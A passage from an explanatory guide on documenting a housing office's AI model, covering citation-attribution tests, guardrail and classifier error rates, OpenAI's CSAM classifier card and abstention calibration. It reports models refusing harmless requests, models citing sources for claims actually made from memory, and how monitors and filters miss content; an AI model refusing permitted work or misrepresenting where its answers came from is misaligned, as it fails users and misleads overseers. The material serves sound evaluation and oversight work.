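4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability (on a log-odds scale) from which sentences were present. The formula gives each sentence a weight, and the fitting method sets most weights to zero.

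The sentences with the largest weights probably affected the answer most. About half the sentences are missing each time, so both copies of a repeated fact will often be missing together.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that, with 32 runs on two small models from 2024, ContextCite matched or outperformed the other methods they tried. ContextCite can also expose planted text. When they hid instructions in the input, it ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation required, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are enough to estimate all the effects at once.

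Neither method is good at detecting answers from memory, because a passage can make an answer more likely even if the model already knew it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a better test in *Cited but Unused*. They replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value has used the passages, while one that still gives the original has answered from memory.

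They tried this with 800 questions on each of six models. Among cases with a clear result, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The four larger models still cited a source for between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory. All six models are small by late-2026 standards and a few years old, so these rates may not apply to current products.

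The rates also depend on the test. One model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when Abbas and colleagues moved the date by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved it by 120 to 200 years, presumably because the model was less likely to accept an absurd date. The rates roughly doubled when they forgot to change the passages' titles. The largest model often pointed out that the value was false, as a good assistant should.

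Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory without changing any facts. An automatic support checker did no better than chance, and neither did ContextCite on the one model they tested it with. They attribute the checker's failure to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. Their experiment doesn't quite show that, because the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory and the checker missed the contradiction, perhaps because it was bad at comparing dates. Their best method was clearly better than chance, but they concluded it was not accurate enough to flag individual answers.

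*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that nobody can establish faithfulness from inputs and outputs alone, and that researchers have to intervene in the parts of the model that produce citations. A housing office can't do that with a commercial model, so it has to rely on testing the model's behaviour.

For an assistant that receives five passages with a total of 75 sentences, the options compare as follows:

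| Test | Extra runs per answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each passage and regenerate | 5, plus repeats with all passages | Wording varies; repeated facts hide each other |
| Remove each passage and recalculate the probability | 5 | Needs probabilities; repeated facts hide each other |
| ContextCite | 32 or more | Needs probabilities; does not detect memory reliably |
| Change a fact and ask again | 1 | Works only for facts that are easy to replace |

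Running ContextCite on all 20,000 monthly questions would take at least 640,000 extra runs, compared with 6,400 for a sample of 200. For most purposes, the office would learn more from changing facts in a test copy of the index. The integrator could replace "30 days" with "26 days" throughout the copy, including in titles, and ask 50 questions about deadlines. If the assistant still answers "30 days" to four of them, the documentation can report that 8% of these answers did not follow the documents. The office should repeat this test for income limits and other figures that change often.

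Removal tests are more useful for a disputed answer, but they work only while the same model version is available. If the developer has withdrawn it by August, the office can still show which passages the model received but can no longer test which of them affected the answer.

### Whether people open the citations

None of these audits measured how often readers open the links. Liu and colleagues warned that users may not open them, especially when an answer seems helpful and sounds confident. Showing more detail won't necessarily help because, as Faizan and Alharthi point out, people may take a rich display of sources and scores as proof that an answer is right.

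The office can measure how often its own residents check the cited sources by counting clicks, without storing who clicked. If residents open a link after 600 of 20,000 answers, they check at most 3% of answers, since some of them may only want the form. Caseworkers and auditors would still need the citations, but at that rate the office shouldn't describe citations as a safeguard that residents use.

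## Describing guardrails and filters

Few residents are likely to check the cited documents, so the housing office's guardrails have to stop most bad answers before residents see them. In the use statement, the office has so far written only that the system prompt and an output filter enforce the ban on eligibility decisions. An auditor can't tell from this how many eligibility decisions still get through, or how many good answers the filter blocks.

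### Where each kind of guardrail acts

The housing assistant could have six kinds of guardrail. All the entries here are invented.

| Kind | What it does in the housing assistant | A fault that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Sends questions about joint tenancies to a caseworker | Stops a question that mentions a joint tenancy only in passing |
| Rule in the system prompt | Tells the model never to state that a household qualifies | The model follows the rule in most answers but not all |
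| Retrieval filter | Removes passages from withdrawn policies | Removes the current rule because someone entered the wrong date |
| Limit on tools and actions | Lets the model search the collection and offer a callback, and nothing else | A new release adds a tool and nobody updates the limit |
| Groundedness check | Compares the draft with the five passages and holds back unsupported statements | Accepts a statement that only an outdated passage supports |
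| Output classifier | Replaces any answer that announces a decision | Blocks "households below the limit qualify" |

A classifier is a model that sorts text or images into categories. It usually gives each item a score, and the system blocks items that score above a threshold. Rules in the system prompt have no threshold, and the model can break them, so the office has to measure how often it does. Retrieval filters and limits on tools are often ordinary software that gives the same result every time. The documentation can list what these filters and limits allow, and an auditor can test every item on the list.

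Retrieval filters need extra care because users can't see their mistakes. If a filter removes the current income rule, the resident gets an ordinary-looking answer and no notice of the removal. The response record should therefore also list the passages that the filter removed.

Developers also train models to refuse some requests. These refusals come from the model's weights, not from a guardrail, but the resident can't tell the difference. The log should record whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, because the office can change a filter's threshold but not the model's training.

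The order of the checks also belongs in the documentation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) is a good example. A language model first checks whether the request breaks the rules. If the request passes, a second model, called the monitor, checks all the text and images that go into the image generator. The monitor then checks the finished image before the user sees it.

### What to record about each one

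Suppose the integrator offers the office a new input classifier that would send requests for an eligibility decision straight to a caseworker. Its invented record might look like this:

| Entry | Eligibility classifier |
|---|---|
| Policy | Requests to decide or predict whether a household qualifies go to a caseworker; questions about the rules do not |
| Version | 1.4, dated 3 November 2026 |
| Threshold | 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
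| Languages tested | English and Spanish, with separate results |
| Miss rate | 10% of 300 requests for a decision |
| False alarm rate | 3% of 2,000 other questions |
| What the resident sees | "Only a caseworker can answer this. Would you like one to contact you?" |
| Who can change it | The integrator, after the head of the benefits team approves |
| What happens if it fails | Questions go on to the model; the output filter still runs, and the integrator gets an alert |

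If a classifier reads its policy as text each time it runs, the policy needs its own version number, because editing one sentence can change what the filter blocks even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes such a classifier. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained for one specific purpose may still do better on complex risks.

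The same report explains that these policy-reading models are slow, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content they assess. This raises the miss rate. If a small classifier forwards 95% of bad content and the slower model catches 95% of what it receives, together they catch only about 90%. OpenAI sometimes runs the slow check in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait. The documentation should state whether each check finishes before the answer appears, because a check that finishes later can't prevent the user from reading the answer.

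Putting a date in a filter's name is a simple way to identify its version. OpenAI's text filter from 2024 is called "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", so a customer can tell which release a test result belongs to. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers* reports that this filter is more accurate than the previous one across forty languages, but the separate miss rate in Spanish would matter more to the office.

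According to the same document, hate-speech filters can raise false alarms because they learn to treat any mention of a group as a warning sign, and the office should test for this. OpenAI's researchers wrote sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 such examples to the training data of an earlier version of their filter raised its average score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The office could similarly ask the same housing question with and without a nationality or a disability and compare how often the filter blocks it.

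The message that the user sees can be part of the safeguard. In November 2026, OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT for people who try to find child abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes how the warnings interrupt the attempt, explain the consequences and point the person towards help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and suspends access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but specialist support stays available. A mistaken block would harm that user far more than it would harm a resident who has to wait for a caseworker, so the record should describe what happens to a blocked user as well as the wording of the message.

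The last entry in the table covers crashes and timeouts. A filter that "fails open" lets everything through when it stops working, and one that "fails closed" blocks everything. The eligibility classifier can fail open because the output filter comes after it. The privacy filter should probably fail closed, since nothing later in the system would remove a resident's personal data.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

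A classifier that catches 90% of what it should and makes false alarms only 3% of the time sounds accurate. Suppose that 400 of the month's 20,000 questions ask for an eligibility decision, and the other 19,600 don't. The classifier then does the following (all figures invented):

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 400 requests for a decision | 360 | 40 |
| 19,600 other questions | 588 | 19,012 |

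The filter blocks 948 questions from residents, of which only 360 ask for a decision. Its precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is therefore 360/948 = 38%. The assistant could have answered the other 588 questions. Precision is low because the base rate, the share of all questions that ask for a decision, is only 2%. A small error rate on the other 98% produces more blocks than a high success rate on the 2%.

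In general,

precision = (base rate × catch rate) / (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

If a vendor tested the same classifier on a set in which half the questions asked for a decision, its precision would be 0.45/(0.45 + 0.015) = 97%. The vendor could truthfully report that figure even though the office would see 38%. The record should therefore include the miss rate and the false alarm rate as well as precision, because those two rates don't depend on the base rate. They can still change if residents phrase their questions differently from those in the test set.

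The formula also shows what to improve. Catching every single request for a decision would raise precision only from 38% to 40%, while cutting false alarms from 3% to 1% would raise it to 65%. The office can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but then it misses more:

| Threshold | Requests caught | Requests missed | Other questions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 392 | 8 | 1,568 | 20% |
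| 0.70 | 360 | 40 | 588 | 38% |
| 0.90 | 280 | 120 | 98 | 74% |

The best row depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If the classifier misses a request, the system prompt and the output filter may still prevent the model from announcing a decision. A wrong block delays the resident and gives a caseworker extra work. With two other guardrails in place, the office could reasonably choose 0.90. If this classifier were the only protection, 120 misses a month would probably be too many.

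Misses are harder to count than false alarms. Caseworkers can look through the 948 blocked questions and mark the ones blocked by mistake. But the 40 missed requests are among the 19,052 questions that the classifier let through, and a random sample of 500 would contain about one of them. To measure the miss rate, the office needs a separate test set of requests that people have labelled. If the classifier misses 30 of 300 requests in that set, the true miss rate is probably between 7% and 14%.

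### When a second filter helps

Suppose the office adds a second classifier, from another company, which also misses 10% of requests for a decision. It may be tempting to multiply 10% by 10% and report that only 1% get past both. The correct formula is

share missed by both = (share that A misses) × (share of A's misses that B also misses)

The second factor is 10% only if the errors are independent, meaning that a request which A misses is no harder for B than any other request. In practice, it often will be harder. Both companies may have trained their classifiers on similar examples, for instance, or both classifiers may be weaker in Spanish. The effect can be large:

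| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Missed by both | Requests per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1% | 4 |
| 60% | 6% | 24 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 10% | 40 |

The office can find out which row applies by running both classifiers on the same 300 requests. If each misses 30 requests and both miss the same 18 of them, the combined miss rate is 18/300 = 6%.

Adding the second classifier also creates more false alarms, and the increase is larger when the two classifiers' errors are independent, even though independence reduces misses. If the second classifier also wrongly blocks 3% of other questions and its errors are independent of the first's, the two together wrongly block 5.9%, or about 1,160 questions a month instead of 588.

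It can be hard to judge from a description whether guardrails are independent of each other. The system card for OpenAI's image generator lists one check on the inputs and another on the finished image, but the same monitor carries out both. The second check has new information because it sees the image, but any blind spot in the monitor could affect both checks.

Filters can catch requests that the model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, a paper from September 2026, reports this overlap in its title. Where there is overlap, a monitor's overall catch rate overstates its usefulness. Its catch rate on harmful requests that the model would have answered is more informative.

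### Published error rates

Published results for text guardrails vary so much that a buyer learns very little from the statement "we use a safety filter." *TRACE* (2026) compared the miss rates and false alarm rates of 18 guardrail models on prompts, models' reasoning and final responses. The balance between misses and false alarms differed substantially between guardrails. The ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2, older open models from Google and Meta, had far more false alarms than misses at every stage.

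A filter that does badly on one subject may do well on another. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three guardrails placed in front of language models, using high-risk medical questions. The smallest ShieldGemma struck a comparatively good balance between catching harmful questions and letting others through. An office that picked its filter from a general ranking could easily pick the wrong one for housing questions.

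The medical tests also revealed a drawback that a filter's error rates don't measure. When a guardrail blocked a question, the user got a standard refusal. Without the guardrail, the model sometimes also refused, but gave a better explanation that fitted the question. In these cases the block counted as correct even though it left the user worse off. The study could detect this only because it scored the guardrail and the model together.

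The models' own refusals vary just as widely. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 language models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. One declined to create a website because it might feature "debatable content". Refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with complying with harmful ones (r = −0.03), so a provider can't use a high refusal rate as evidence of safety.

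Tests of over-refusal usually consist of harmless requests that sound harmful, so the 40.70% doesn't mean that this model refuses two in five ordinary requests. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) explains that the tests use such requests because a guardrail that reacts to alarming words without considering the context will block them. The housing office should include similar questions in its own test, such as "My partner hits me. Can I take his name off the tenancy?", which mentions violence but is a question that a resident needs answered.

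One way to reduce such errors is to judge the answer instead of the question. *Safe responses matter* (2026) does this for models that handle both text and images. Several small classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it generates a response, and the system blocks the response only if most of them flag it as unsafe. In the training data, only harmful questions that had led to harmful answers counted as unsafe, so a worrying question with a safe answer can get through. However, the system has to generate an answer before it can reject it.

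Many published tests contain only one of the two error rates. The ChatGPT Images 2.5 card reports what happened to prompts that OpenAI had designed to produce forbidden images:

| Outcome | New model (Sunburst) | Previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 77.0% | 75.2% |
| Blocked | 21.9% | 23.1% |
| Unsafe image shown | 1.09% | 1.64% |

OpenAI states clearly that the difference in the last row is not statistically significant and that such prompts are not representative of normal use. It also breaks the results down by subject, which is useful because unsafe images got through for 0.52% of the sexual prompts and 2.86% of those about wrongdoing. But every prompt in the test was an attempt to get a forbidden image, and the card contains no false alarm rate, so a system that refused to draw anything would have received the best possible score in the last row, 0%.

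### OpenAI's card for its child-abuse image classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image contains child sexual abuse material (CSAM), along with a model card. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes this card as the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST, which makes free safety software, worked with OpenAI on the launch and so is not neutral, but its account of the card's contents is specific.

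Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but new images have no fingerprint on file, and generative AI has made them easy to produce. A classifier can flag these new images, and OpenAI's also has a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated.

The data came through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects reports of such material. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that the partnership let OpenAI train and test the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. OpenAI (2026) includes sections on how it assembled the dataset and removed duplicates, which can inflate a classifier's score if copies of its training images appear in the test.

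The most important result is that the main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. The classifier was therefore between two and a half and four times as likely to miss an image tagged as Black. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that, if the test set reflects reality, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

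An average alone could have hidden this gap, a risk Mitchell and colleagues warned about when they proposed model cards. If one in ten test images had been tagged as Black and the rate for the rest had been 88%, the overall rate would still have been 85%.

The figures don't show what caused the gap. The tags are US racial categories, which, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, don't measure physical appearance, so the result isn't a test of skin tone. They expect OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement. They also suspect that other companies' classifiers have similar gaps, but outsiders can't check because no other provider has published a card.

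The classifier also does worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. If a video platform sampled frames and sent them to the classifier, that use would therefore count as "never tested".

The card discusses in detail how catching more abuse images leads to more false alarms, which an organisation needs to know before it chooses a threshold. It also warns that precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. This base-rate problem is more severe here than in the housing example, because only a tiny share of uploads on most platforms show abuse.

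OpenAI therefore ran a second evaluation on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abuse images. Images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which is consistent with that reduction (1/0.52 is 1.9). This ratio isn't enough to determine the precision, which might have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. But reviewers would have to look at only about half as many images for the same result.

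Three early partners tested the classifier too, and Newsroom America lists their results:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

These numbers cannot be meaningfully ranked because they measure different things. The 72% is the precision for the most certain flags, the 90% is the catch rate for one type of image, and the share of bans depends partly on invideo AI's own rules.

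### How much to publish

In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, which appeared seven months before OpenAI's card, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) argued for publishing this kind of information. Fewer than five commercial classifiers for unknown abuse images existed at the time, and buyers often couldn't find out how they worked. Some vendors train on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimate. The second approach can miss images in which the child's face isn't visible. A platform that knows about this weakness can send such images to human reviewers.

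Disclosure also lets people compare products and gives providers a reason to improve them. Now that the November card has included a breakdown by race, other vendors' customers can ask for the same.

The main objection to documenting a filter's weaknesses is that it helps people evade the filter. François and colleagues reply that attackers find weaknesses anyway. They point to cybersecurity, where most experts agree that relying solely on secrecy does more harm than good, and that it is better to have several layers of defense so that a single failure isn't enough for an attack to succeed.

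This is a good reply to companies that publish nothing, but a less convincing argument for publishing everything, because a provider can have several layers and still keep some details secret. No one can tell from a catch rate of 61.3% across a large test set which image will pass. An exact threshold, a list of trigger words or a collection of inputs that got through would help an attacker much more and add little to a buyer's comparison.

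Publishing a filter's miss rate is harder to justify when the rate is high, because it may encourage people to try to get past the filter. For most systems, the benefit to buyers and to the people the filter protects still seems greater than that risk. Where even a few successes could do severe damage, it makes sense to show the figure to regulators and independent testers first and publish it after a fix. OpenAI's Images 2.5 card reports only that its biological-risk monitor has "comparable rates of recall and precision" to those of its text monitors. Readers learn nothing from this comparison unless they already know how well the text monitors work.

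The sensible proposal, then, is to publish the design and the error rates, and to restrict the details that someone could use in an attack:

| Information | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Kinds of guardrail, their order and their policies in plain language | Everyone |
| Miss and false alarm rates by language and group, with a description of the test set | Everyone |
| Languages, formats and groups not yet tested | Everyone |
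| Exact thresholds and the full instructions given to a classifier | Deployers and auditors, under contract |
| Trigger lists and inputs that got through | The people who fix the filter, and auditors |
| Flaws that the provider has fixed | Everyone, in general terms |

For the last row, Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose giving safety flaws public identifiers, much as the software industry does for security flaws. A deployer could then check whether its version includes a particular fix.

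OpenAI similarly lets anyone read the card but allows only approved organisations to use the classifier. These organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Restricting access also makes it harder for offenders to test images against the classifier.

Some companies stay silent for the more ordinary reason that no provider wants to be the first to publish imperfect results. François and colleagues suggest that a trusted organisation such as NCMEC could keep a secure set of verified images and run each developer's classifier on it. The developer would get back results by group and type of image in a standard format, without seeing the images. Every classifier would be tested on the same images, and no developer could train on them. The organisation would need to keep adding new material, or the results would gradually become less relevant to what offenders are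 producing.

The housing office can use the same idea on a small scale. An auditor could keep a set of 300 labelled requests for a decision that the integrator cannot see, and run them through the filters after every change. The office could then publish both error rates on the public card and keep the threshold of 0.70 in its contract with the integrator.

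## Describing how the system handles uncertainty

A filter that blocks eligibility decisions won't stop the assistant from answering a permitted question wrongly, such as by giving a deadline of 30 days when the actual deadline is 14. To prevent such errors, the system has to estimate which answers are likely to be wrong and treat them differently. Under Memorandum M-26-04, the language models that US agencies buy should acknowledge uncertainty, but each provider has to decide what else its system does with uncertain answers.

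### Five sources of doubt

The right response depends on where the doubt comes from. If a question is ambiguous, the resident can clear it up in a few words. If the collection has no document on the subject, asking her for more detail is pointless. The housing assistant's documentation could list its rules like this (all invented):

| Source of doubt | Example | How the software detects it | Rule |
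|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant document | "Can I keep a dog?" | No passage scores above a set minimum | Abstain; offer a caseworker if it is a housing question |
| Conflicting documents | The handbook gives 30 days, a leaflet gives 14 | A check compares dates and figures across passages | Follow the document that takes precedence; if neither does, hand over to a caseworker |
| Ambiguous question | "Do I have to report it?" | The answer depends on what "it" is | Ask back once |
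| Fact that may have changed | The income limit, which the office reviews every July | The document is past its review date | Answer with a caveat that gives the date |
| Unreliable model | A rule with several overlapping exceptions | Estimated confidence is below 80% | Abstain and offer a caseworker |

If none of these applies, the assistant answers. The order of the checks also matters. A question like "Do I have to report it?" may return no good passage just because it is vague, so the assistant should ask what "it" means before concluding that the collection has nothing on the subject. The response record should store which rule applied. Otherwise, staff can't tell whether a rise in abstentions comes from a missing document or a worse model.

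The office also has to define what counts as an abstention. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses an automatic grader that counts "I don't know", other expressions of high uncertainty, and responses that point out a problem with the question as abstentions. By that standard, "You probably have to report it, but I'm not certain" could be an abstention. The office should count it as an answer, because a resident may act on it.

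AbstentionBench, a public test from 2025, covers several of these sources of doubt. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), its 20 datasets contain questions that are unanswerable for six kinds of reason, such as a missing premise. Each dataset also includes answerable questions, so a model can't get a good score by declining every question. The main result, as *EARS* (2026) summarises it, is that even strong reasoning models frequently answer when they should abstain. Because AbstentionBench sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable, it doesn't measure whether a model holds back on an answerable question that it would get wrong. The office has to test this itself.

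### How systems estimate confidence

Software can detect a missing document or an old date fairly easily. It is harder to estimate how reliable the model's answer is, and each of the four common methods has its own weakness.

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to use token probabilities. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the letter C a probability of 0.46 on a multiple-choice question, its confidence in C is 46%. For a short written answer, developers can ask the model whether its own answer is true or false and use the probability of "true". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both techniques in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In longer text, probabilities also depend on wording, since a model may divide its probability between "within 30 days" and "no later than 30 days". Training can also distort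 them. A chart reprinted by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage works even with closed models that hide their probabilities, but Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found this less accurate than reading the probabilities directly. Stated percentages can be far off. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted how likely learners were to get each step of a problem right, and overestimated their success by 33 to 47 percentage points on average. These predictions were about students, so they don't show how well the model judges its own answers.

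A developer can also ask the same question several times and compare the answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model may give incompatible answers in different runs when it lacks the necessary knowledge. Comparing answers misses consistent mistakes, however. For example, GPT-4.1's inflated predictions about students were quite stable, with a correlation of about 0.77 between runs. Retrieval can make this worse. If the passages contain only the old income rule, every run will probably repeat it.

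The last method is a separate check of the evidence, such as the groundedness check among the office's guardrails. It can catch a deadline that none of the passages contains, but it can miss answers that rest on an outdated passage or on the model's memory. *Twin Worlds* (2026) points out that research on abstention has largely ignored how the supplied documents influence the answer. A method that works well for a model alone may therefore work less well in a RAG system.

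The documentation should name the method used to estimate confidence, because "80% confidence" can mean a probability of 0.8, a number the model wrote, or agreement among four out of five runs.

### Calibration

The office has to check the confidence scores against real results to see whether the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. In a well-calibrated system, about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

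The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

Suppose the office runs 1,000 new test questions with abstention switched off, and the assistant answers 880 correctly. These questions are harder on average than the 600 from October, so the two results aren't comparable. No answer had a confidence below 40%. (All figures are invented.)

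| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 50 | 50% | 20 | 40% | 10 points | 0.5 |
| 60–80% | 100 | 70% | 60 | 60% | 10 points | 1.0 |
| 80–100% | 850 | 98% | 800 | 94.1% | 3.9 points | 3.3 |

The ECE is 0.5 + 1.0 + 3.3 = 4.8 percentage points. Confidence is higher than accuracy in every row, so the assistant is overconfident. The ECE alone wouldn't show this, because it measures the size of the gaps but not their direction.

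A low ECE also doesn't guarantee a useful score. If the software gave every answer a confidence of 88%, the ECE would be zero, but nobody could use the scores to decide which answers to hold back. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the three bins above, it is about 0.75, counting ties as half.

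### What an abstention threshold costs

The office can now choose a confidence below which the assistant abstains:

| Threshold | Answered (coverage) | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 (100%) | 880 | 120 | 88% | 0 |
| 60% | 950 (95%) | 860 | 90 | 91% | 20 |
| 80% | 850 (85%) | 800 | 50 | 94% | 80 |

With a confidence threshold of 80%, errors fall from 120 to 50. But the assistant abstains on 150 questions, and it would have answered 80 of them correctly. The gain depends on the confidence scores being informative. If the assistant abstained on 150 random questions instead, it would avoid only about 18 errors, and its accuracy on the questions it answers would stay at 88%.

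The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 3, for example, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The thresholds would score as follows on the 1,000 questions:

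| Penalty for a wrong answer | No threshold | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **880** | 860 | 800 |
| 1 | 760 | **770** | 750 |
| 3 | 520 | 590 | **650** |
| 9 | −200 | 50 | **350** |

The resident with the working daughter may have to repay months of benefits if she gets a wrong answer, whereas she may have to wait a day for a caseworker if the assistant abstains. A penalty of at least 3 therefore seems reasonable, which favours the 80% threshold. The office could use a lower threshold for questions about opening hours.

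The public card should describe the test set and report that the assistant answered 850 of 1,000 questions, 800 correctly and 50 incorrectly. It shouldn't print the 94% accuracy without the 85% coverage, because a system can reach a very high accuracy by answering only the easiest questions. The card should also report the 80 correct answers lost to abstention, since a buyer needs enough caseworkers to handle those questions. The office can count them only by running the test with abstention switched off, so the contract should guarantee access to that setting. The 88% accuracy measured that way can go into the technical file with the calibration table, because residents never use that configuration.

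### Why models guess

Many tests score a system by the share of all questions it answers correctly. By that measure, the 80% threshold lowers the assistant's score from 88% to 80%. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring is a major reason models hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible falsehoods.

Some of these errors originate in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, a well-calibrated model will make errors about arbitrary facts even if its training data contain no errors. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce such errors, but developers also choose models by their benchmark scores, and of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know"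 and the tenth gave only partial credit.

The same team tested a remedy in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Four leading models from 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions. Each model then answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, right answers fell from 71% to 61% of all questions, while the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. This is the housing office's tradeoff on a larger scale. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would have ranked the safer version lower.

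Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how the test scores errors and abstentions. When they did this, the consistency check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. The housing office could also state a penalty in its system prompt, but these results suggest it shouldn't rely on the model to apply the penalty correctly.

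### Recent hallucination results

Models have become much better at handling uncertainty in the past year. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall in subjects such as law and health. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 67, although the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

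Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, so its score of 67 implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. It answered the remaining 9% only partially or not at all. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which it defines as

wrong answers / (wrong + partial + unanswered)

The rate for Fable 5.2 is about 12/21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the third-lowest, at 8%. A model can do well on this measure by declining most of the questions it can't answer, even if it answers few correctly.

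The housing assistant's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. With the 80% threshold, its 50 errors are 5% of all questions, 5.9% of its answers, and 25% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. By the last measure, a system that never abstains has a "hallucination rate" of 100%, even if only one in a thousand of its answers is wrong. Reporting the counts avoids this confusion.

Models also differ widely in how often they abstain when they should. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented species names and explicitly allowed them to respond "NA". The models made up an answer in 33.6% of cases overall, with rates ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama 3.2 model. The full GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-5 nano, at 2.5%, so a buyer can't assume that the larger model is better at abstaining.

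None of these results applies directly to an assistant that answers from retrieved documents. But the office can use the same method by asking the assistant 50 questions about forms that don't exist and counting how often it explains how to fill them in.

### How people respond to expressed doubt

When a system answers despite some uncertainty, people may miss or misread that uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 participants to judge from a model's explanations how likely its answers were to be right. The models were all from 2024 or earlier, and their internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. For participants who read the standard explanations, the AUC was only about 0.6. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

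People were better at judging the model's answers when the wording matched its confidence, for example "I am not sure" when confidence was low. Steyvers and colleagues showed this by selecting the matching cases from a larger experiment. However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those with "I'm completely sure it's". *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that another 2024 experiment, by Kim and colleagues, also found that reliance and trust were very sensitive to phrasing. The office should therefore document the exact phrases that residents see and the confidence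 range that triggers each one.

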